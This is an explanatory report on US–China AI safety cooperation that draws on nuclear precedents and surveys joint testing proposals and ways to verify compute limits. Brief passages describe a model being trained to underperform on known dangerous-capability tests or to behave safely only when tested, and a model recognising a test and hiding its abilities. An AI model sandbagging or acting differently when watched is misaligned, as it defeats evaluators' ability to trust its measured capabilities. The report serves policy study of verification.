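### Locks for a rival's warheads

During Agnew's 1982 visit, his Chinese hosts asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent a warhead from detonating without the right code. The locks make it hard for a rebellious officer or a terrorist to use a seized warhead, which makes everyone within its range safer. Agnew passed on the request and supported it, but Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

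The legal argument is doubtful. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but a lock is not a weapon. It also forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but it recognises China as one of the five nuclear powers. American secrecy law was probably a greater obstacle, because it strictly limits what anyone may tell foreigners about warhead design.

There were also better reasons to hesitate. A lock that is hard to bypass usually has to be built deep into the warhead's firing system. An American engineer advising on such a lock would have to discuss how warheads work, and might reveal how to defeat American locks. A safer weapon is also easier to use as a threat. If leaders trust that nobody can fire a missile without permission, they can send it out on a truck or a submarine and keep it ready to launch.

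Insensitive high explosives, which are less likely to go off in a fire or a crash, raise the same difficulty. Hecker considers their use in Chinese warheads an important safety improvement. But the Cox committee listed China's acquisition of information about them among the losses to espionage, because they also suit warheads on mobile missiles.

Despite the refusal, China had help from Russia. Chinese weapons institutes began working with Russian ones in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker suggested that Russia might already have helped with the locks. Most of the Russian–Chinese work he has found in open sources concerned weapons science, and very little concerned security or safety.

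### Jeffrey Ding on tacit knowledge

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when states help their rivals in this way. He argues that it depends on how complex the safety technology is. A state can share a simple technology by conveying the idea, without handing over designs. In the early 1960s, for example, the Kennedy administration deliberately let Moscow know that American warheads had locks, hoping that the Soviets would build their own.

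A complex technology also requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Engineers have to see how a system fits the weapon and discuss what went wrong when they tried it. This takes repeated contact between people who trust each other, and the conversations can easily stray into secrets. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons scientists built such contacts, and in December 1994 their governments signed an agreement on exchanges about warhead safety and security. The US–China exchange had no comparable agreement and ended before it covered warheads.

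Ding's argument explains why the vault was a good first project. The two sides could share sensors and accounting software without discussing warheads, and the visits let their scientists learn to work together. His argument explains less well why Washington ruled out warhead safety from the start, even though Hecker already had willing partners at CAEP. Politics seems to have mattered more in that decision. Russia knew as much about warheads as the United States did and urgently needed help. China had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 American ones, so it had more to gain from any conversation.

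Tacit knowledge should also be sceptics' greatest concern. Hecker concludes that China wanted to learn how American laboratories did science more than it wanted particular secrets, which soon go out of date. Scientists who returned from the West brought back American practices, such as checking computer models against experiments, and CAEP rebuilt itself largely on the American pattern. Hecker presents this as evidence that China did not simply steal its success. It also means that visitors may leave with valuable knowledge that a document check will not catch.

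### Measuring each other's explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union had gone further in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (150,000 tonnes of TNT), but the US government suspected that some Soviet tests had been larger. On 17 August, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and on 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

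The Americans preferred to measure the yield with a cable in a hole near the warhead. The shock wave from the explosion crushed the cable, and electrical pulses sent along it showed how quickly the intact part was getting shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the yield could be calculated from the speed. Each side could also compare this result with recordings from distant earthquake sensors to help interpret other tests. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990 with new verification rules, which allowed the host to block signals that might reveal a warhead's design.

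The experiment succeeded because the two governments had already agreed on what to measure and what the limit was. The visitors needed one number, which they could obtain from outside the warhead. The exchange with China never had a measurable target like this. It aimed to build trust and good practice, which are worthwhile but much harder to show to a congressional committee that asks what the country received in return.

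### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear case shows that rivals can work together on guarding something dangerous without helping each other build it. It also suggests that the choice of subject matters more than general goodwill. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that affect what the institutes can do.

The first difference is that the two governments owned the warheads, the material and the laboratories, so they could agree to open a vault. Private companies own most frontier models, and neither CAISI nor CnAISDA can make a developer give them access. The comparison holds better for open-weight models, which both sides can already examine.

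Software is also easy to copy. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, the accounts will show that it is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and AI laboratories must rely on guarding access. Safeguards on open-weight models are also weaker than warhead locks, because anyone who downloads a model can make as many copies as they like and practise on them until the safeguards fail, whereas a warhead lock has to resist a thief with a single stolen weapon. However, copying also makes simple safety tools almost free to share, as Shanghai AI Lab's use of British testing software shows.

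The yield of a nuclear explosion is a physical quantity, so two competent teams measuring the same explosion should get roughly the same answer. AI has no comparable unit, and a model's score for hacking ability depends partly on the testers' methods. The two sides could agree on a narrow test, but a government would still have to decide what score is too dangerous, and no treaty sets a limit. Researchers are working on ways to check claims about computing power or training runs, which may be easier to measure than danger.

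The most serious difference is that learning to test an AI model well is close to learning how to improve it, whereas learning to measure a shock wave does not teach anyone to build a better bomb. Testers have to draw the best possible performance out of a model, and much of that skill is tacit. An institute that sent its best testers to work beside Chinese colleagues for months, as the nuclear scientists did before the vault demonstration, would be sharing some of what makes American and British AI strong. The seismic proposal shows that China also has reason to be careful. China's test-site institute refused to share even recordings of mining blasts, and a Chinese laboratory may be just as reluctant to let foreigners see how its models fail.

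## Proposals for joint research and joint tests

Joint work on AI safety would help a rival more in some areas of research than in others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperating in four areas. The paper has 22 authors, including Bengio, Thurnherr and two researchers from RAND, a large American research organisation. One of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, so the paper comes partly from people who favour contact. It still concentrates on the dangers and leaves the benefits to later research.

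### How joint research can help a rival

Safety research can make AI more capable for everyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings, which makes it both better behaved and more useful. Joint work can help one side more than the other, which worries whichever country is ahead. It can also expose secrets outside AI. For example, estimating what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A malicious partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or use shared computers for its own projects.

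Bucknall and colleagues rate each area of research against these four risks. Verification means checking claims about a model or the computers used to train or run it. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, and infrastructure covers shared software and computing power.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
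| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The researchers conclude that verification and protocols are the best areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't advise against the other two. The ratings are their own judgements and aren't based on measurements. They rate no area worse than moderate, but a security agency might well give a joint hacking test a worse rating.

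Protocols are the safest option because they contain what everyone already knows, which also limits what either side can learn from them. Their value depends on whether anyone changes practice afterwards. Governments can also use them as a political weapon. World trade rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, and Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese firms have used a UN agency to push through standards that China could then enforce on foreign companies, though they consider this the exception in Chinese standards work.

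### Who already writes papers together

American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has remained so since, although most of the research still comes from Americans working without foreign co-authors.

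This shows that scientists in the two countries can work together on the subject, but it is weak evidence that institutes can. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it stops before the Beijing Academy's listing and most of the other disputes covered here. University researchers also choose their own partners and publish their results, while an institute's most useful knowledge is often unpublished.

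More recently, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes a cooling in relations with China, including the US government's investigations of Chinese researchers in the United States under the China Initiative (2018–2022). It also finds that Britain and Germany are closely integrated with American AI research but not with Chinese research. The British institute has more political freedom to work with China than the American one, but fewer academic ties there to build on.

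### RAND's case against technical cooperation

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* appeared on 30 January 2025, twelve days before CnAISDA launched. It recommends talking to Chinese experts now, because later cooperation may depend on people who already know each other. But it advises against discussing technical matters, since many safety techniques are dual-use.

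Some safety techniques have that second use from the start. RLHF can teach a model party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. Others need adapting. For example, a developer can take a test of hacking skill and train a model on it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is meant to show whether a system is safe to use, but in a few cases its discoveries have unexpectedly inspired more efficient designs. These are especially welcome to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

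RAND's broadest argument is that if Chinese AI becomes more reliable, China's armed forces and industries will trust it with more important work, just as seatbelts and brakes let people drive faster. That would make China a stronger competitor, and it might put systems that are safer but still unreliable into places where a failure could start a crisis.

This argument has some merit, but it would also count against things the US government already does. CAISI publishes how attackers can hijack Chinese AI agents, and a developer that fixes those weaknesses has a more trustworthy product to sell. If making a rival's AI more reliable were always a mistake, CAISI should keep these findings to itself. Few people would want that, because Americans use these models too.

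RAND also considers the argument that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, and answers that even a few months' lead could be important. Chinese models are roughly six to nine months behind, so a technique that saved their developers three months would close a large part of the gap. RAND's answer is much weaker for knowledge that doesn't speed up development, such as how to define an incident.

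For now, RAND prefers subjects such as risk management, red lines, incident reporting and how to run an institute. The United States might learn more than it teaches on some of these. All three AI regulations then in force in China required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design it.

### Where the 2026 proposals draw the line

Writers in 2026 have been more willing to discuss testing, but they disagree about what to hold back. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries share how to run a test but withhold its contents and findings. They could discuss how to organise a red team, or how to use one model to probe another. They could also discuss experiments in which people with different levels of training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, to see whether a model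 helps them more than published literature does. Each side would withhold the exact methods that make a model misbehave and the biological knowledge that marks a dangerous threshold.

Separating running a test from knowing its contents is harder in a conversation between specialists than in a written plan. If a Chinese scientist asks why the British chose one stand-in experiment over another, a good answer would explain which step of the dangerous procedure is hardest, which is what someone making a weapon needs to know.

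Knight and Singer apply the same principle to safeguards. They would discuss filters and usage restrictions, which sit outside the model, and avoid anything that requires access to its inner workings. This protects American companies' secrets, but filters are also the safeguards most useful to a censor. An institute worried about both theft and censorship will find few safeguards it can discuss without hesitation.

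Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, judges a safety technique by its effects. If it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but neither safety nor capability has a unit of measurement, and a 2% overall gain in capability could include a much larger gain in hacking ability. In his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risk for its own reasons and the two exchange information without bargaining. He thinks specialists can often tell in conversation whether the other side has done serious work on a risk, even when they can't trust its claims.

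MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also reject bargaining. They want government specialists to regularly exchange testing protocols and red-teaming methods, with chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, goes further, proposing joint red-team exercises with strict protection for intellectual property. Such protection can cover code and data, but testers would still remember which methods worked.

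According to *MAD problem* (2026), an Economist article, the two countries could instead agree on common measures of dangerous behaviour and keep the results secret. Jeffrey Ding told the magazine that data for monitoring safety are hard to tell apart from data that help development, so withholding results might calm both sides. Secrecy would also hide most testing mistakes, because two laboratories that use the same test and never compare scores won't discover that they are running it differently.

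Open-weight models avoid some of this secrecy because both sides can inspect them. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper therefore propose a working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly and might later draft shared standards for high-risk open models. They also warn that each side will be tempted to use safety standards against the other. For example, a standard that treated open release as inherently unsafe would mostly hurt Chinese companies.

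### Why evaluations are the hard case

To test for a dangerous capability, an institute has to get the model to show it, and the methods for doing so often improve the model's performance outside the test too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling models to "think step by step", which researchers found made them much better at many tasks. The instruction is useful in evaluations, and some developers have since built it into their products. An institute that discovered a similar method today and explained it to a Chinese partner would be giving Chinese developers an easy way to improve their models.

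A developer can also use a good test to measure its progress. Someone building a model to break into power stations needs to compare this week's version with last week's, and a carefully designed set of hacking tasks makes that possible. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that persuasion strong enough to recruit spies and ways of disrupting an enemy's AI have military or intelligence value, as hacking does, and that neither government is likely to give them up.

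Private test sets also lose their value once a developer has seen them and can train on the answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the opposite tactic, in which a developer trains the model to do badly on known tests of dangerous skills, or to behave safely only on those tests. The institute that shared the set would no longer be able to rely on it for its own testing either.

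*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google, Singapore's institute and three other organisations tested a Google model on private questions. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data while working on it, to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. The pilot ran on an American chip in Google's own cloud, and a Chinese institute would have to trust both. An enclave also does not protect the know-how that testers pick up when they discuss why a model failed.

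Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals start with evaluations that involve no secrets, such as tests of whether a model produces false or biased content. This is awkward for China because its own standard counts some true statements about its political system as violations. Tests of how well a model does ordinary work avoid both secrets and disputes over political content. Even close allies Britain and the United States planned to begin their joint testing in 2024 with a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*.

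### A joint test with invented numbers

Suppose a British institute and a Chinese laboratory each download the same open-weight model. They agree on 200 harmless office tasks, such as correcting a spreadsheet or finding a date in a long contract. They write the tasks after the model's release, so its developer can't have trained on them. Each side runs the test on its own computers. The British count 60 successes and the Chinese count 84. (These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented.)

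The scores are 30% and 42%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from roughly 3 to 21 points. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the real difference could be small or very large.

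Because the two sides used the same tasks, they can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing results task by task. Suppose both succeeded on 50 tasks, only the British on 10, only the Chinese on 34, and neither on 106. The gap comes entirely from the 44 tasks on which their results differ, and a calculation that pairs the results by task narrows the interval to about 6 to 18 points. The two teams read their logs for those 44 tasks and find three differences in method, which the British then remove one at a time.

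| Change to the British run | British successes | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 24 |
| Accept correct answers in any format, as the Chinese did | 70 | 14 |
| Let the model run small programs, as the Chinese did | 79 | 5 |
| Use the Chinese prompt, which tells the model to check its work | 83 | 1 |

The change in scoring takes almost no work, since the British can re-mark their saved answers, but the other two changes need new runs. Chance could easily produce the remaining gap of one task. The size of each effect depends partly on the order of the changes, because a model may use a tool properly only when the prompt tells it to. A careful team would try the changes in other orders and repeat each run several times.

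Using the same method as the Chinese side doesn't make that method right. If the Chinese side had accepted half-finished spreadsheets as correct, its figure of 84 would be too high, and a fair comparison would lower it. The two sides would have to decide what counts as success, and that discussion might be the most useful part of the exercise.

If the laboratories had published separately, readers would have seen scores of 30% and 42% without knowing why they differed. After the comparison, both laboratories know that the model was the same, that their methods produced nearly all of the gap, and which settings to record in future. Each has also seen whether the other hands over its logs and admits a marking error. If a government had decided to treat a score of 40% as a warning, only one laboratory would have raised the alarm. With agreed settings, each could run its own secret tests at home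 and more easily interpret a warning from the other.

The exercise shows each partner some of what the other knows about elicitation. The Chinese prompt revealed only a little, since it added four successes. Sharing a published prompt gives nothing away, but an institute's best unpublished method could add forty successes, so the partners should agree beforehand to use only published prompts and tools. They should also expect not to be able to reuse the 200 tasks in later tests, and might as well publish them. The test gives no direct evidence about hacking or biology, where the same settings could have quite different effects.

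### Steps from least to most sensitive

The proposals can be roughly ordered by how much harm a partner could do with what it learned, and there is a serious objection to each of them.

| Step | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| 1. A shared vocabulary, including what counts as an AI incident | Both sides can adopt the same words and go on doing different things |
| 2. Explaining published methods | Chinese laboratories can already read them |
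| 3. Separate runs of harmless tasks on an open-weight model, followed by a comparison | It doesn't measure danger, and the comparison could turn into a lesson in elicitation |
| 4. Open research on verification | A partner could plant a flaw that later lets it cheat |
| 5. Research on safeguards for open-weight models | Safer models will win customers and military uses, and some safeguards help censors |
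| 6. Discussing how to organise dangerous tests | Specialists can't explain the method well without revealing the contents |
| 7. Sharing the dangerous tests | The tests can guide someone who wants to build the capability |
| 8. Joint tests of unreleased models | A rival gets an early look at the most capable systems, and companies may stop cooperating |

The objection to the first two steps is that they may achieve little, so trying them mainly risks wasting time. Developers may also read about a method without adopting it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research finding that Chinese laboratories acknowledge Western practices for defining and testing dangerous capabilities but have not adopted them systematically. Explaining the methods might help if the obstacle is practical, but it won't if developers have no reason to spend the money.

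AI incidents are the most practical subject for a shared vocabulary. IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a simple but formal notification arrangement, which would put an agreed definition of an incident to immediate use.

The harmless comparison seems the best first joint test, provided it treats both countries alike. Some people in China suspect that requests for safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technology. *MAD problem* quotes Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment on Chinese strategists' general distrust of agreements with a technologically superior partner. A test that showed only a Chinese model's failures would confirm that suspicion, so the partners could run the tasks on one Chinese and one American open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss.

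Verification research carries a risk of sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing it by developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. This would make a planted flaw harder to hide, though a skilfully made one might still go undetected.

Research on safeguards requires more care, but filtering training data looks suitable for joint work. Casper and Mindermann report that careful filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release. If the model never learned how to grow a dangerous virus, a user can't restore that knowledge just by removing the model's refusals. Filtering also does little to make the model better at anything else, so RAND's worry about second uses mostly doesn't apply. A detailed list of what to remove would be a guide for someone making a weapon, so the partners should share ways of building and checking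 filters without sharing the list. Better filters would help censors somewhat, but Chinese developers already have to screen their training data for political content.

An institute should be careful about discussing dangerous tests, but the US and Chinese governments may soon do so. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Some topics are fairly safe, such as how many people a laboratory study needs or who should be allowed to stop it. Questions about what makes a particular test difficult are much riskier, and a tester should be free to refuse them without first asking a diplomat.

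The last two steps are not feasible for now. An institute that shared its dangerous tests would lose an important means of checking Chinese models and might help improve those models. Joint tests of unreleased models would need permission that neither side's institutes can give. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skill. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and in July it still limited the more capable one to approved American users. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that neither country has given any institution clear responsibility for evaluating frontier models.

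The British institute and Shanghai AI Lab could run the harmless comparison without waiting for that to change. Both already use Inspect, so their logs would have much the same format, and they can test open-weight models without any company's consent. CAISI could probably take part without breaching export rules if the tasks, prompts and tools were all public before the first meeting.

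## Checking a rival's claims about its AI

Testers can repeat a rival's test of an open-weight model because they can download the model. They cannot download a closed model or a past training run, so an institute must take a rival's claims about either on trust or find other evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal verification scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets.

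*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how close the available methods come to checking a rival's claims about its AI. The RAND working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

### Three kinds of claim

A developer might claim that its new model can't help a novice make a pathogen. To believe this, a rival needs evidence that someone ran the tests properly and that the tested model is the one in use. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, helps confirm that the model is the same, because changing a single weight changes the code. But often there is no claim to check. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese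 developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

A rival might claim that a training run took fewer than 10^25 operations. Computing needs chips and electricity, so it leaves physical evidence. An inspector can count the chips and measure the power, but also has to rule out the use of other chips elsewhere.

Claims about conduct are the hardest to check. A promise not to deploy a model is about the future, and keeping it means not doing something. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring a company's products would reveal only some violations because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state could use a model for cyberattacks, disinformation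 or its own AI research without offering it to the public. Evidence of such uses would have to come from continuous records of what the chips are running, or from people who know how the model is being used.

A rival that wants to cheat will evade whichever check is weakest, so even excellent tests of declared models do little to prevent cheating if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

### Inspecting a declared data centre

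The owner first declares its sites and chips. Inspectors then count the chips, check the identity numbers of a random sample against the manufacturer's records, and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. Tamper-evident cameras record the site between visits. This process reveals the location and size of a country's data centres. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than the models, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

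To check what a rival's chips are doing, rather than only count them, inspectors could attach sensors that measure electrical current, or network taps that record some of the data passing between chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electrical current in an Nvidia H200, an AI chip. The published recordings include training hidden inside work that the operator had declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to log what enters and leaves a cluster, but does not try to find undeclared chips.

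Either side might suspect that a sensor was also a spying device, so both would have to examine its design and take random samples apart. Sensor readings are also imprecise, so they could miss small violations. Taps that capture all the traffic between chips would need changes to the surrounding hardware. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with visits and cameras, but AI sensors are still at the research stage.

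### Records from the chips

Chips could also keep records of their own work. A security feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could issue a signed certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. An inspector who trusts the chip could check the signature without seeing the model. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

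This method gives the most direct view of what a chip has done, but it depends entirely on the chip's security. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD. The problem is worse between rivals, because Chinese inspectors would have to trust a signature from an American-designed chip, and American inspectors one from a Huawei chip. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

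Another proposal puts a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that this processor could record how much computing a run used and which data went into it. Both sides could inspect a small, simple processor more thoroughly than a whole AI chip, though they would still have to build and install a great many of these processors.

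### Re-running part of a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps. A checker can repeat a few of those steps to see whether the developer really performed them. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out one version of the method:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one it saves the model's state at the start, a list of the data used, and the weights at the end.
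2. It publishes a fingerprint of these records, so that it can't change them later without detection.
3. A random number that did not exist when the developer published the fingerprint selects a few segments.
4. The checker re-runs those segments and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The checker needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the checker draws *k* at random, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5% false, 60 draws give a 95% chance. The checker may still fail to recognise a false segment it has drawn. Two honest runs can differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways, so the checker has to allow some difference. *SciCheck* compares the difference with how far the weights moved during the segment. A skilled cheat could try to invent records that stay within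 the allowance, and Baker and colleagues want further tests to catch this.

Researchers have shown that the method works on a small scale. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu (2026) combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs. He tested this on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee re-runs random parts of a training job, and the company that ran it is paid only if all those parts pass. These systems were designed for scientists and paying customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a much stronger opponent, a government willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

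Repeating a declared training run exposes the weights, data and training code, so rivals could do it only in a secure facility. It can confirm that the run took place, but not that it was the only one. The checker must also confirm that the run started from random weights, because otherwise a developer could do part of the training beforehand and declare only the rest.

### A test room that neither side controls alone

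Baker and colleagues describe a small computing centre that both sides guard. If British testers were checking a Chinese model, the British would supply and operate the computers so that they could trust the results. The Chinese would control the building and everything that leaves it, so that they could trust that nobody was taking the model. They would search people leaving for storage devices and might have to shield the room against radio signals. The model and the test questions would go in, and only a short result, such as a pass or a score, would come out.

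This is the best way to check a closed model's test results, and it would expose little as long as the results stayed short. It could still fail if the Chinese developer brought a safer model than the one it uses, which is why the two models' fingerprints have to match. It could also fail if the model recognised that it was being tested and hid its abilities, or if someone had planted a flaw in the computers.

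Nobody has announced such a room for rival governments. The closest demonstrations are two pilots in which every participant wanted the pilot to succeed: Google's double-blind pilot with Singapore's institute, and a pilot of confidential safety tests that UK AISI ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could replace the guarded room. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and runs the model on a test question. It then converts the calculation into equations and produces a short proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's chips.

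The difficulty is that making the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the computing needed for proofs of running models, a low-compute form of fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven open problems that block practical use. The calculations it measured were far smaller than a frontier training run. A proof also covers only the calculations that the developer chooses to prove, so it can't rule out a second, secret model.

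### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared and giving them regular private meetings with inspectors, so that anyone who notices a false statement can report it. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission.

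Governments could use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence sooner than any of the new technology, but nobody knows how reliable these methods would be. A small, loyal team might keep a secret, and AI is reducing the number of engineers a project needs. Interviews can reveal more than either side intended, unless both agree on the questions in advance. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden data centre would take a serious legal risk unless Beijing had agreed to protect such reports. Evidence from a government's own spies may convince that government, but it can't easily publish the evidence, and the accused state will deny it.

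### Did the run stay below 10^25?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set computing limits. One of them would ban training runs above 10^25 operations, and two would require a licence for runs of that size or larger.

Suppose a developer claims to have stayed below 10^25. Its data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. The run lasted 30 days, and the chips achieved 40% of their maximum speed on average. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is

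10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

The claim is false, but only by about 4%, so a small error in any of the four inputs the inspector has to confirm could reverse the result.

| Input | Actual value | Value that gives exactly 10^25, if the others stay the same | How an inspector could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 9,645 | Count them and check for hidden rooms |
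| Maximum speed of each chip | 10^15 operations a second | 9.65 × 10^14 | Identify the chip and the number format it used |
| Share of that speed achieved | 40% | 38.6% | Power sensors, network taps and re-run segments |
| Length of the run | 30 days | 28.9 days | Continuous power records |

The number format matters because many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The share of maximum speed at which the chips ran is the hardest input to confirm. If the sensors can narrow it only to between 36% and 44%, the total lies between 0.93 × 10^25 and 1.14 × 10^25, and the inspector can't tell whether the developer broke the limit. The inspector could avoid measuring the share by assuming that the chips ran at full speed, but then a developer could prove that it had complied only if it used no more than 3,858 chips for the month. An agreement would work better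 if it left a wide gap between the amount of computing it allows and the amount its members fear.

Undeclared chips cause a different problem. Suppose the developer declares only 8,000 chips, which perform 8.3 × 10^24 operations in the month. Another 1,646 chips running the same way at a secret site would bring the total to 10^25. Alternatively, 500 secret chips could make up the difference in about 99 days, if the developer could combine their work with the declared run. Even accurate measurements at the declared site would not reveal the violation.

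### Could anyone check an agreement with China?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could make a safety pact without trust if each had enough confidence that the other was also constrained. Sceptics doubt that any inspection system could provide this confidence, and their best argument is that sites can be hidden. Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-class chips, which draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In the study behind the 10-megawatt figure, detection software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The 1,646 secret chips in the example would draw less than 2 megawatts.

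Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a state has taken trouble to hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Most of these 1.12 million chips probably have ordinary owners, but they would be enough for more than 100 clusters like the one in the example.

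The best way to deal with hidden chips is to track them from the factory, so that inspectors don't have to find them later. This is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the memory and machines they require. But Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories, so China would have to admit inspectors there as well. Tracking new chips also wouldn't cover the millions already sold, so inspectors would need declarations, purchase records and informants to find those. A hidden site needs builders and suppliers as well as engineers, and any of them might reveal it. Fewer companies can build sites in more unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model.

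Efficient models are a harder problem, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. A limit that catches dangerous models today will miss some of them in a few years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would soon be looking for very small sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training, with monitoring starting at 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could perform that many in 18 days. Baker and colleagues concede that no limit on computing can hold for ever. In their view, governments can use verification to monitor the most advanced models while preparing defences against what those models can do. That is useful, but it is a much narrower aim than keeping dangerous AI out of everyone's hands.

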